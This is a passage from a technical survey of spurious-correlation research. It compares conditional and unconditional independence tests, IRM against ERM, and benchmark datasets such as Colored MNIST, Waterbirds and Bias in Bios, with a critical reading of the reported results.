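The unconditional test is the wrong one for these data, because making a model pass it would limit the model's accuracy and could push it towards using the cue. To pass, the model must output 1 equally often at both values of the cue, while the true frequencies are 80% and 20%. Its error rates at the two values must then add up to at least 60 percentage points, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%. It can reach 70% only by using the cue, for example by outputting X_c when Z = 0 and changing most of the 1s to 0s when Z = 1. A model that uses only X_c can pass only if its output doesn't depend on X_c either, which leaves it guessing.

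### Passing the right test

Even with the right graph, passing the test does not prove invariance, although failing it is evidence of reliance. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons. First, the test compares distributions, whereas invariance concerns each input individually. Second, independence can appear even when Z affects the output, for example because some values of the cue are missing from the training data or because the graph omits a common cause of Z and X.

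Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a model with two possible outputs, no set of independences puts any lower limit on $P(f(X(z)) = f(X(z')))$, the probability that the output stays the same when the cue changes from $z$ to $z'$. They use examples of the following kind. A model adds the cue $Z$ to a fair coin, modulo 2, where the coin stands for some other feature of the input. The output is 1 half the time at either value of the cue, yet every output flips when the cue does. They also prove that when all variables are discrete, in almost every causal model the only invariant predictors are those whose inputs the cue does not affect, so if the cue affects every feature, an invariant predictor has to be constant.

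Anthis and Veitch nevertheless describe the tests as equivalent to counterfactual fairness in the right context. The results are compatible because Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel exactly, and in the coin example they do. The assumption seems reasonable for a model trained in the ordinary way, since nothing in that training favors exact cancellation. It is harder to defend for a model trained to pass the test, because such training rewards independence however the model achieves it, including by balancing one use of the cue against another.

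In practice this may matter less than it could in theory. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) reports that in simple synthetic settings, predictors trained without a penalty changed with Z, while those trained with any of three independence penalties were counterfactually invariant. One of the three penalties failed completely when the number of dimensions rose to 20.

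Another option is to generate the missing inputs. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, trained an image generator to redraw chest X-rays as if the patient's recorded race or sex had been different, and checked whether a diagnostic model's predictions changed. On synthetic data, the method flagged 96.1% of biased models, but also 22.0% of fair ones. It assumes that an image consists of the sensitive attribute and other factors independent of it, and it removes whatever predicts the attribute from the image's internal code. If the disease is more common in one group, signs of the disease also predict the attribute, so the generator may remove some of them, which is the same problem the unconditional test has.

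### Training text classifiers to pass

Veitch and colleagues turned both tests into training penalties. Each penalty measures how far the distribution of the model's outputs at Z = 0 is from the distribution at Z = 1, either overall (unconditional) or within each label (conditional). The measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when the two distributions are identical. They then fine-tuned the language model BERT with one of the two penalties at various strengths.

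In one experiment, researchers added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". The suffix was the cue, and they sampled the reviews so that the suffix matched the rating in only 30% of cases. Because the cue was artificial, they could swap the suffixes and count how many predictions changed. Predicting a rating from a review is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the right one. At its best, it reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the unconditional penalty.

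The unconditional penalty also greatly reduced accuracy, because with 30% agreement, a model that passes the unconditional test exactly can be right at most 80% of the time. This limit follows from the same argument as the 70% cap.

A more natural experiment used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment. The model predicted either whether readers had found a review helpful (the causal task) or whether the product carried the tag "Clothing" (the anti-causal task). To test the models, Veitch and colleagues swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews, which changes sentiment only partially. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks, but the unconditional penalty made them *more* sensitive in the anti-causal task. The label-generated example above suggests why, since a model there could pass the unconditional test and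 beat chance only by using the cue.

In the helpfulness task, Veitch and colleagues set the strength of the association by requiring different numbers of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews. This makes the rating a direct cause of the label, so the task is not quite an example of confounding. The unconditional test is still correct, because the core feature and the rating are connected only in that both cause the label.

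They also varied how often sentiment and label agreed in the test data. Models trained without a penalty lost accuracy as agreement rose from the 30% in the training data, and at 80% the helpfulness model did worse than chance. Accuracy was most stable in models with the matching penalty, but the penalty lowered accuracy on data like the training set.

The last dataset was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the link between negation and contradiction described earlier. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so this too is an anti-causal task. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss in overall accuracy, while the unconditional one did not improve on ordinary training. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair, so it passed both tests perfectly even though its worst-group accuracy was zero.

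### Invariance and accuracy on new data

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest error on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on new data. The new data must have the same causal graph and label frequencies, and may differ only in the distribution of the confounder or in the selection rule. These conditions are enough for anti-causal tasks. Causal tasks with selection also require the association to be purely spurious. Causal tasks with confounding require this too, and the core feature and the confounder must contribute additively to the label.

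The AND example breaks this last condition. Y is 1 in half the cases with X_c = 1, because U is 1 half the time. If U is 1 only 20% of the time in new data, that share falls to 20%, and the accuracy of "answer X_c" falls from 75% to 60%. The overall frequency of Y = 1 also changes, which the theorem excludes too. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes the general problem that the relation between the observed causes and the label can change from one environment to another when some causes of the label are unobserved. A drop in accuracy on new data is therefore weak evidence of reliance on a cue, because a model that ignores the cue may also lose accuracy.

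Requiring invariance can also discard useful information. Suppose the label Y and the cue Z are each 0 or 1, and the input is just the number Y AND Z. The cue affects this number, so an invariant predictor cannot use the number and must give the same answer for every input. But whenever the number is 1, the label is 1 in every environment, and a model that uses this always does better. Veitch and colleagues show that such losses do not occur when the association is purely spurious and every value of the cue occurs with more than one label. The invariant predictor with the lowest error then also has the best worst-case performance of any predictor.

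### No single constraint for every mechanism

Kaur and colleagues extend the analysis to several attributes at once and to all four of their relations between an attribute Z and the label. Their main graph assumes that the core features X_c cause the label. Under that assumption, X_c satisfies these independences:

| Relation of Z to the label | What the core features satisfy |
|---|---|
| Independent | $X_c \perp Z$ and $X_c \perp Z \mid Y$ |
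| Label-generated | $X_c \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Confounded | $X_c \perp Z$ |
| Selected | $X_c \perp Z \mid Y$ |

Each of these also holds within a single environment E. If the core features themselves vary between environments, only the within-environment versions remain valid.

They then show that a model must satisfy the same constraints for its error to stay the same when the strength of the link between attribute and label changes. If the model's output violates an independence that X_c satisfies, the output must depend on the attribute, and changing that link changes the model's error.

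The impossibility result follows from the table because no entry appears in all four rows. If an algorithm always enforces the same constraint, one can construct a dataset whose mechanism makes the core features violate it, and on that dataset the constraint works against a model that uses only the core features. This holds even with a single attribute. The result helps explain why earlier comparisons of training methods found none that did well on every kind of shift.

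The theorem is too strong as stated. A model that always gives the same answer is a counterexample to the conclusion that a model trained with the wrong constraint cannot have the same error everywhere. It satisfies every constraint, and its error stays the same as long as the label frequencies do. The result matters for models that are meant to be accurate.

The proof also assumes that the relation between X_c and the label never changes, which is hard to reconcile with a confounder that affects the label. In Kaur and colleagues' synthetic confounded data, the confounder often raises the label by one in the training environments but never in the test environment, so the relation changes.

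An appendix to the same paper also limits the impossibility result to tasks in which the core features cause the label. If the label causes the core features instead, the constraint $X_c \perp Z \mid Y$ and its within-environment version hold for all four relations, so a single constraint is enough.

### Digits with shifted colour and rotation

To test this on images, Kaur and colleagues used handwritten digits sorted into two classes. Colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments and in 10% at test. They also rotated the digits independently of the label, by 15° and 60° in training and 90° at test. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the best achievable accuracy was 75%. In their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), the user specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and the method applies the matching penalty. The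 table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| IB-IRM, a variant of IRM | 49.9 | 61.4 | 49.3 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

When both attributes shifted, IB-IRM did best of the 14 specialized methods compared with CACM. CACM did better, but its 54.1% accuracy was not much above the 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison was uneven because only CACM received the colour of each training digit, while the other methods received the images and the environments. Part of CACM's advantage may therefore come from the extra information.

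Better evidence comes from small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in which lighting was a label-generated cue. Kaur and colleagues gave the same method the same information and changed only the constraint. Accuracy was 72.7% with the unconditional constraint, 76.2% when they held the environment fixed, 79.7% when they held the label fixed, and 85.4% when they held both fixed. Holding the environment fixed as well as the label helped because the environments contained different toys, so the core features varied between them. On the digits, whose core features did not vary between environments, the same step raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%. The wrong constraint was also more sensitive to the weight of the penalty. As they increased the weight, accuracy fell below 40% with the environment alone held fixed but barely changed with the correct constraint. Even so, a badly chosen penalty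 can still be better than none, since every constraint beat ERM's 65.5%.

The Waterbirds results suggest that accuracy depends on more than which independence constraint a method enforces. In the original version of that dataset, every method received the background labels, and CACM reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.5%. C-MMD, an older method that also compares backgrounds within each label, reached 77.0%, while DANN, which compares them without conditioning on the label, reached 78.5%. Since C-MMD enforces essentially the same independence as CACM, something else must explain the gap between them, such as how each method applies its penalty.

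These image experiments cover only independent and label-generated attributes. Kaur and colleagues tested the other mechanisms on synthetic data with two input features. As the theory predicts, the conditional constraint did better for label-generated and selected cues, and the unconditional one did better for confounded cues.

### Inferring the mechanism

Choosing the correct test of reliance therefore requires finding out which mechanism is at work. Data can settle part of this. Ordinary statistical tests can check whether an attribute is independent of the label, and comparing environments with the procedure of Kaur and colleagues described earlier can sometimes also separate the three mechanisms.

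The test works because the environment affects the cue. If the label also affects the cue, as in Y → Z ← E, the cue is a collider, so holding it fixed makes the label and environment dependent. This dependence rules out selection, under which the label and environment would be independent given the cue. Holding both the cue and the label fixed then makes the input independent of the environment if the cue is label-generated, but not if it is confounded, because in that case the label is also a collider, between the core features and the confounder.

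The procedure can go wrong if the selection rule changes between environments. Suppose one hospital discards three quarters of the records in which cue and label disagree, and another discards half. Given the cue, the label depends on the hospital, so the procedure rules out selection and wrongly indicates that the label generated the cue. This mistake doesn't affect the choice of test, because the conditional test is correct for both mechanisms.

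Choosing a test requires only part of the classification. If the label causes the core features, the conditional test is right for all three mechanisms. If the core features cause the label, the right test depends on whether the cue is confounded. Where the procedure fails, we can determine whether the cue is confounded only by knowing how the data arose.

The causal structure is often easy to determine. For MNLI, the instructions to the annotators are enough to establish it. Veitch and colleagues call the task anti-causal, and Kaur and colleagues call the negation words label-generated. Both descriptions lead to the conditional test.

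The correct test is less clear for a dataset of satellite images labelled by land use. Kaur and colleagues classify the region as confounded, because ease of collection made some regions over-represented for some labels. Under their main graph, this makes the unconditional test correct. But editing a satellite photograph would not change how the land is used, so the task is anti-causal and the conditional test is correct, unless the labels came from people looking at the images.

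For some data, both tests give the wrong result. In a causal task, the label may produce the cue while a common cause affects both. The unconditional test then fails a model that doesn't rely on the cue, because the label affects the cue. The conditional test fails the same model because holding the label fixed links the core feature to the common cause. Veitch and colleagues mention a similar difficulty when the cue and the core feature share a cause. For instance, a hospital with its own style of token may also have older patients, whose lungs look different.

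Fawkes and Evans give a rule that covers such cases. If a model is invariant, its output is independent of the cue given any set of variables that meets two conditions. The set must block every non-causal route from the cue to the output, and it must contain no consequence of anything on the causal routes. When the label and a common cause both produce the cue, holding both of them fixed is enough. That requires a record of the common cause. Without one, the only option left is to change the cue itself.

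## Text experiments that create a shortcut in three causal ways

To compare the three mechanisms in text, Grunenwald and colleagues made three versions of each of three datasets, adding a label-generated cue to one, a confounded cue to another and a selected cue to the third. They trained one classifier with ERM and one with IRM on each of the nine versions, then tested both on data in which the cue was misleading. IRM did better in all nine cases, which is good evidence that it can work under more than one mechanism if the environments are suitable. But the nine versions differ in too many other ways to show whether one mechanism is harder to deal with than another.

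Earlier papers had also generated data from causal graphs. For example, *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) describes a set of artificial sentences with a confounded cue. Grunenwald and colleagues added a comparison between mechanisms on the same real texts.

### How IRM works

IRM looks for a representation of the input for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. Searching for this directly is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues turned the requirement into a penalty. Grunenwald and colleagues used that version, which minimizes

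$$\sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Here $R^e(\Phi)$ is the model's average error in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With two classes, Φ(x) is the model's log-odds for one of them. The multiplier w stays fixed at 1 during training. The gradient shows whether the error in an environment would fall if all the model's scores were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero in every environment, the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall in any of them.

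Suppose a cue agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while a core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in both. A model that uses only the cue does best on the pooled data by giving odds of 4 to 1 that the label matches the cue. These odds are too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the gradients are about 0.139 and −0.139. With λ = 100, the two penalties add up to 3.84, while the errors, measured by cross-entropy (the usual training loss), add up to 1.00. A model that uses only the core feature and gives the same odds has the same total error and no penalty. ERM would combine the two features, but IRM favours the core feature alone.

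To use IRM, researchers must know which environment each example came from, but they don't need to know which feature is the cue. The strength of the cue must also differ between environments. If the cue agreed with the label 79% of the time in one environment and 81% in the other, the penalty in the example would be only 0.04.

A model can have a penalty of zero and still use the cue, because the penalty depends on only one number per environment, and a model with hundreds of weights can often make two numbers zero in many ways. A model that gives every class the same score also has a penalty of zero.

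### Three recipes

The first dataset has 100,000 Amazon book reviews, and the task is to predict whether readers found a review helpful. The second, AG News, has 127,600 news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The third, IMDB Genres, has 87,533 plot descriptions of thrillers and romances. The classes are balanced in all three. Grunenwald and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for training, split equally between two environments. They used another 10% for validation on data like the training data and the last 10% for an inverted test set.

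- **Label-generated cue.** They changed 20% of the training labels at random. They then inserted a word that stood for the label, such as "moon" or "sun" in the book reviews, before every common function word ("the", "of" and so on). The word agreed with the label with probability 0.70 in one environment and 0.90 in the other. In the test set it always stood for a wrong label.
- **Confounded cue.** They gave each text a hidden class C, which was random for half the texts and equal to the original label for the rest. Where C differed from the original label, C replaced it with probability 0.8, or 0.5 in the IMDB data. The inserted word stood for a noisy copy of C, which was wrong with probability 0.01 in one environment and 0.10 in the other. In the test set the copy was always wrong, and Grunenwald and colleagues scored the predictions against the original labels.
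- **Selected cue.** They inserted nothing and instead chose which texts to keep, so that 70% or 90% of them fitted a pattern. In the book reviews, helpful reviews had four or five stars and unhelpful ones had one or two. In the IMDB data, romances had long descriptions and thrillers short ones. In AG News, each category went with one quarter of the range of article lengths. The test sets contained only texts that broke the pattern.

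All the experiments used the same classifier. DistilBERT, a small language model, turned each text into 768 numbers by averaging over its words, and only a linear layer on top of these numbers was trainable. Because DistilBERT was frozen, ERM and IRM worked with the same features, so any difference between them comes from the training objective.

It also limits how far the results extend, since practitioners often train the whole language model. A network large enough to fit every training label has almost no error in any environment, so IRM's penalty is close to zero whatever the network relies on. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM may behave differently in such models.

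### Nine comparisons

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Cue | Dataset | ERM, ordinary data | IRM, ordinary data | ERM, inverted data | IRM, inverted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounded | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
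| Confounded | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounded | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selected | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selected | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selected | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM was better by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points on inverted data, but worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on ordinary data, where the cue is still useful.

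Guessing gives 50% on Amazon and IMDB but 25% on AG News, which has four classes. ERM's 11.7% on the book reviews is far below chance, so the model must have been following the misleading word. Its 41.7% on AG News is well above chance, which means the text often outweighed the inserted word. IRM also beat chance by more on the confounded news articles (69.9%, about 45 points above) than on the confounded book reviews (63.8%, about 14 points above).

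IRM reduced reliance on the cue but did not always remove it. On the confounded book reviews, the model still used the inserted word. Its accuracy on ordinary data was 83.3%, whereas a model that ignored the word could not have exceeded 80%, because the recipe replaces 20% of the original labels. If the validation set kept the original labels, that limit does not apply, but then a model that ignored the word should not have dropped to 63.8% on test data that differed only in that word.

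Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracy on inverted data, which someone training a model for real use would not have. This probably matters little for label-generated and selected cues, because all four values of λ they tried beat ERM by a wide margin with a fifth of the labels changed.

The confounded results are less reliable. In the same search for λ, ERM did better than IRM on confounded data at every value of λ and every level of label noise. On the book reviews with 20% noise, for example, ERM reached 75.2% and IRM with λ = 100 reached 72.3%. This contradicts the main results and the paper's statement that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM. The search may have used data confounded in a different way, but the paper does not say so.

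### The mechanisms are not matched

ERM's accuracy on inverted data varies a great deal between mechanisms, but this variation doesn't simply rank them by harm, because the recipes also differ in how strongly the cue predicts the label in training. On the book reviews, such a ranking would make label-generated cues by far the most harmful. The table, worked out from the appendix, shows how often the cue and label agree, in per cent, in the two environments. For AG News, it assumes that a wrong copy of C is equally likely to be any of the other three classes.

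| Cue | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 70.0 and 90.0 | 70.0 and 90.0 | 70.0 and 90.0 |
| Confounded | 86.0 and 94.1 | 83.5 and 91.6 | 80.0 and 86.8 |
| Selected | 70.0 and 90.0 | 70.0 and 90.0 | 70.0 and 90.0 |

The confounded cue is stronger on average, which should make ERM rely on it more. It also varies less between environments, by 7 or 8 points instead of 20, which should make it harder for IRM to detect. Neither difference is inherent to confounding.

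Label noise also differs. The confounded recipe changes 20% of the labels in the book reviews, 30% in AG News and 12.5% in the IMDB data. For selected cues, the noise seems to vary between datasets. ERM's main results for Amazon and AG News (54.4% and 75.6%) are close to those in the search for λ without noise (55.5% and 75.4%). Its main result for IMDB (20.9%) is much closer to the search result with 20% noise (20.0%) than to the one without noise (54.2%). ERM's low result on the selected IMDB data may therefore be mostly due to label noise.

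The test sets also differ in how often the cue misleads. A label-generated cue is wrong in every test example, but the confounded cue would still point to the original label in a quarter of the Amazon and IMDB examples if C arose in the test set as it did in training. Two of the mechanisms use an artificial word repeated throughout the text as the cue, while the third uses length or sentiment. Inserting "moon" before every "the" creates a more regular cue than most natural ones.

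Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, show how much reliance can vary when the mechanism stays the same. They generated points in a plane from a graph in which A causes B, and mixed in points for which they set B independently of A. They then trained small neural networks to predict A, using ERM or a resampled version of it. Because A is the label, B is a label-generated cue. When a straight line could separate the two values of A, ordinary ERM ignored the cue until about 99% of the training points carried the correlation. When the correct boundary was complicated, smaller networks relied on the cue more than larger ones. When the classes overlapped, so no boundary could be perfect, larger networks relied on it more, especially if few points broke the correlation.

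The confounded recipe has another problem. Grunenwald and colleagues describe the hidden cause, C, as drawn at random in the main text, but in the appendix C equals the original label half the time. The inserted word therefore carries information about what the text is really about, which a purely confounded cue in a causal task would not. Even a model that ignored the word would fail the unconditional test for reliance, and it would also fail the conditional test because both C and the original label affect the training label.

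It is also unclear how well the datasets represent causal and anti-causal tasks. Grunenwald and colleagues call the IMDB task anti-causal because a film's genre shapes the words of its description, and they call the AG News task causal because an article's content determines its category. But a news story's subject shapes its words in much the same way, so AG News looks anti-causal too unless people assigned the categories by reading the articles. The distinction largely disappears under the confounded recipe, because a program computes the training label from the original label and C, and that training label does not cause the text in any of the datasets.

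### The gap between environments and label noise

Two further experiments are easier to interpret because they change one quantity at a time. In the first, Grunenwald and colleagues varied the difference in cue strength between the two environments. For label-generated and selected cues, they kept the average agreement at 85%, so a 20-point gap meant 75% agreement in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRM has no instability to detect. They report that IRM often began to discard the cue even when the gap was small, and that its accuracy on inverted data tended to rise as the gap grew. This fits the formula, in which the penalty on a model that uses only the cue grows with the square of the gap.

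For confounded cues, the experiments varied the copy's error rate around an average of 0.05, with gaps of up to 0.18. Centering a gap of 0.18 on 0.05 would require an error rate of −0.04, which is impossible, so the larger gaps cannot have followed the stated procedure.

The second experiment varied the share of wrong training labels. The search for λ included the same kind of variation and gives exact figures. The accuracies below are percentages on inverted data, with λ = 100 for IRM.

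| Cue | Dataset | ERM, no noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, no noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 41.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 80.7 | 30.9 | 73.3 | 80.5 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 51.6 | 7.5 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| Selected | Amazon | 55.5 | 27.3 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| Selected | AG News | 75.4 | 36.6 | 83.1 | 77.9 |
| Selected | IMDB | 54.2 | 12.6 | 70.7 | 68.5 |

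Noise makes the core features less useful in training and leaves the cue as useful as before, so ERM relies more on the cue. IRM's accuracy changes much less, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on how much noise the designer adds. Without noise, ERM beat IRM on the label-generated version of AG News, with 80.7% accuracy to IRM's 73.3%.

### Gender and profession

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested gender, a cue that was already in the text rather than one they had inserted. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. A classifier that sees only the text can often infer gender from names and pronouns. The researchers formed ten pairs of professions, each with one mostly male and one mostly female profession in the data, such as physician and nurse. They resampled the biographies so that 99% of people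 in one training environment and 80% in the other had the usual gender for their profession, while nobody in the test set did. They also changed 25% of the training labels, because the text otherwise reveals the profession too easily for gender to matter much.

Mean accuracy on the inverted test sets was 43.35% for ERM and 78.78% for IRM. IRM had the higher mean for all ten pairs, though for DJs and paralegals the gain was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy was 8.4% with ERM and 47.1% with IRM, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

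They chose five pairs of professions whose biographies DistilBERT represents similarly and five whose biographies it represents very differently. ERM averaged 28.3% on the similar pairs and 58.4% on the dissimilar ones, while IRM averaged 72.3% and 85.3%. Gender is presumably more useful when the professions are hard to tell apart. The ten pairs are not independent evidence for this, because nurses, psychologists and paralegals are the only mostly female professions among them. In a supplementary experiment with six professions and a single training run, ERM reached 70.6% on inverted data, where guessing gives about 17%.

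The cue in this experiment is more realistic than an inserted word, but the correlation is not natural. The designers resampled the biographies, keeping them according to both gender and profession, which makes this a selected cue in this report's terms. They also chose the 99%, 80% and 0%, and natural environments may not differ so conveniently. The experiment measures reliance only through accuracy, unlike another in which the designers planted actors' names in film reviews.

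### Why the impossibility proof does not rule out IRM

Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint suits every mechanism, and they list IRM among the methods the proof covers. It is therefore unclear how IRM could do well with all three kinds of cue.

The answer is that IRM uses a different sort of constraint. The constraints in the proof concern whether the core features are independent of the cue or of the environment, such as $X_c \perp Z$. IRM instead aims for

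$$Y \perp E \mid \phi(X),$$

where φ(X) is the model's representation of the input and E is the environment. In words, once the representation is known, the environment should give no further information about the label. This constraint is missing from the list on which the proof relies. The core features satisfy it under every mechanism, because Kaur and colleagues assume from the start that the relation between the core features and the label never changes. As worded, the theorem covers IRM, but the proof does not.

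Even a constraint that suits every mechanism can be too weak to make a model ignore the cue. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, IRM had no consistent advantage over ERM, even for label-generated cues. On their synthetic data, IRM was 68.4% accurate and ERM was 73.3% accurate. On photographs of toys with varied lighting, the two were nearly equal, with IRM at 66.7% and ERM at 65.5%.

An earlier comparison, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020), found that the mechanism did matter. It tested IRM and ERM on versions of Colored MNIST with label-generated, confounded and selected colours. IRM clearly beat ERM on the first two, although its error rate on the confounded version was still 45%, not much better than guessing. On the selected version, the two methods did about equally well. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to selection that depended only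 on the image, which leaves the relation between whole images and labels unchanged, so with enough data ERM also learns to ignore the colour.

But the amount of label noise also differed. Ahuja and colleagues changed 25% of the labels in the other versions but none in the selected one, so the digit alone determined the label there. Grunenwald and colleagues apparently added no noise to their selected book reviews and news articles either, yet IRM still had an advantage. Perhaps a linear layer on a frozen encoder cannot predict the category perfectly, so length or sentiment still helps it in training.

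IRM's success may depend more on what changes between environments than on how the cue arose. For the confounded cue, Grunenwald and colleagues varied only how accurately the inserted word reflected C. They point out that IRM would fail if the hidden cause's effect on the label varied instead, because no stable relation would remain. IRM can also fail if the hidden cause is more common in one environment than in another. In the earlier example with Y = X_c AND U, IRM would then penalize a model for using the core feature.

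Anti-causal tasks raise a similar difficulty when the label frequencies change. Suppose a word appears in 80% of romance descriptions and 20% of thriller descriptions. If half of all descriptions are romances, 80% of those with the word are romances. If only a fifth are romances, that share falls to 50%. The word's frequency within each genre stays the same, but the best prediction from it changes, so IRM would treat it as unstable. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced in every environment, which avoids this problem in their IMDB experiments but leaves open how IRM would perform when label frequencies vary.

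## Image datasets with a controlled spurious feature

Research on shortcuts in image models draws heavily on five datasets. In four of them, the designers added the spurious cue to the images. The fifth, CelebA, uses a correlation that was already in the data.

| Dataset | Label | Cue | Link in training | Link in the test set | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | colour | colour fits the label in 80% and 90% of images | 10% | label-generated |
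| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 95% of each class has its usual background | 50% | label-generated |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | as found | as found | unknown |
| UrbanCars | urban or country car | background, second object | 95% for each cue | 50% for each cue | label-generated, twice |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | dog breed | background | 97% and 87% of each breed has its usual background | 0% | program sets both |
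| Spawrious, many-to-many | dog breed | background | each pair of breeds always has its own pair of backgrounds | pairs of backgrounds swapped | program sets both |

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard set of grey handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0, and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1. A program flips a quarter of the labels at random, then colours each image red or green so that the colour matches the resulting label at the rates in the table. Because the program chooses the colour based on the label, the cue is label-generated, despite the collider reading discussed earlier. Arjovsky and colleagues don't name a mechanism, but Ahuja and colleagues call the colour anti-causal, which means the same as label-generated.

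*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the dataset to two bits of input, one for the digit and one for the colour. In this form we can work out the best strategy by hand. Across the two training environments, the colour is right 85% of the time and the digit 75%. When they disagree, the probability that the colour is right is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.85 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.15} \approx 0.65.$$

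A model that minimizes errors on the pooled data should therefore always predict the label from the colour, which would give it 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test. The ERM model of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. Their IRM model scored 70.8% and 66.9%, and a model given only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

The result depends on the label noise, even when the causal graph and the strength of the cue stay the same. If the program had flipped 10% of the labels instead of 25%, the digit would predict the label correctly 90% of the time, and when the digit and the colour disagreed, the digit would be right with probability 0.61. The best model would then always follow the digit and would score 90% in the test.

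### Assigning a cue and selecting for one

For the selected version of Colored MNIST mentioned earlier, Ahuja and colleagues gave each digit a random colour, then kept the image with probability 0.9 if the colour fitted the label and 0.1 if it did not. (The second training environment used 0.8 and 0.2.)

With 1,000 digits, 500 of each class, assigning colours at 90% gives 450 fitting and 50 non-fitting images per class. Random colouring gives 250 of each per class, and the filter then keeps 225 fitting and 25 non-fitting images. The proportions are the same, but the filter discards half the images. Since the filter depends only on the label and the colour, it doesn't change the mix of handwriting among images with the same label and colour.

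With equal label noise, the two recipes would produce the same joint distribution of digit, label and colour, so no training method could do systematically better on one than on the other given the same number of images. IRM's failure to beat ERM on the selected version, described earlier, must therefore come from the lack of label noise, not from the selection.

The recipes do differ under intervention, as the mechanisms did in the earlier example. Changing a label and rerunning the program changes the colour if it was assigned based on the label, but not if it was chosen at random.

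A bigger practical difference is that selecting ordinary photographs can introduce cues the designer didn't intend. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) describes training sets drawn from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The task is to detect one object, and a second object serves as the cue. Each set has 2,000 images, and each object appears in half of them. Across the sets, the share of images with the second object that also contain the first ranges from 2.5% to 97.5%. If the second object were a computer mouse, the selected photographs would also contain desks and screens, and these would become cues too. Painting a digit red adds no other cues, and the designer can also paint the same digit green to create the matched pair needed to test reliance directly.

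In the confounded version of Colored MNIST, the image is usually green if the program flipped the label and red if it did not. The flip affects both the label and the colour, so the causal graph is right. The problem is that the colour alone barely predicts the label, because the two classes are about equally common and flips are therefore equally frequent under both labels. The colour helps only when combined with the digit, through the rule "trust the digit if the image is red and reverse it if green". That rule is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test. A check for correlation between colour and label would miss this pattern.

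### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The label determines how likely a bird is to be placed against an ocean or lake rather than a forest, so the cue is label-generated. Sagawa and colleagues describe the background only as spuriously correlated with the label. In nature, as described earlier, the bird's characteristics are a common cause of both the background and the label.

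In the test set, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water, so background and class are uncorrelated rather than inversely correlated. A model that classifies by background alone gets 50% accuracy overall and 0% on two of the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training frequencies when they report average accuracy. ERM reached 97.3% on this weighted average and 60.0% on the worst group.

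CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The official test split keeps the correlation between hair colour and gender, so researchers see its effect only when they score the groups separately. ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

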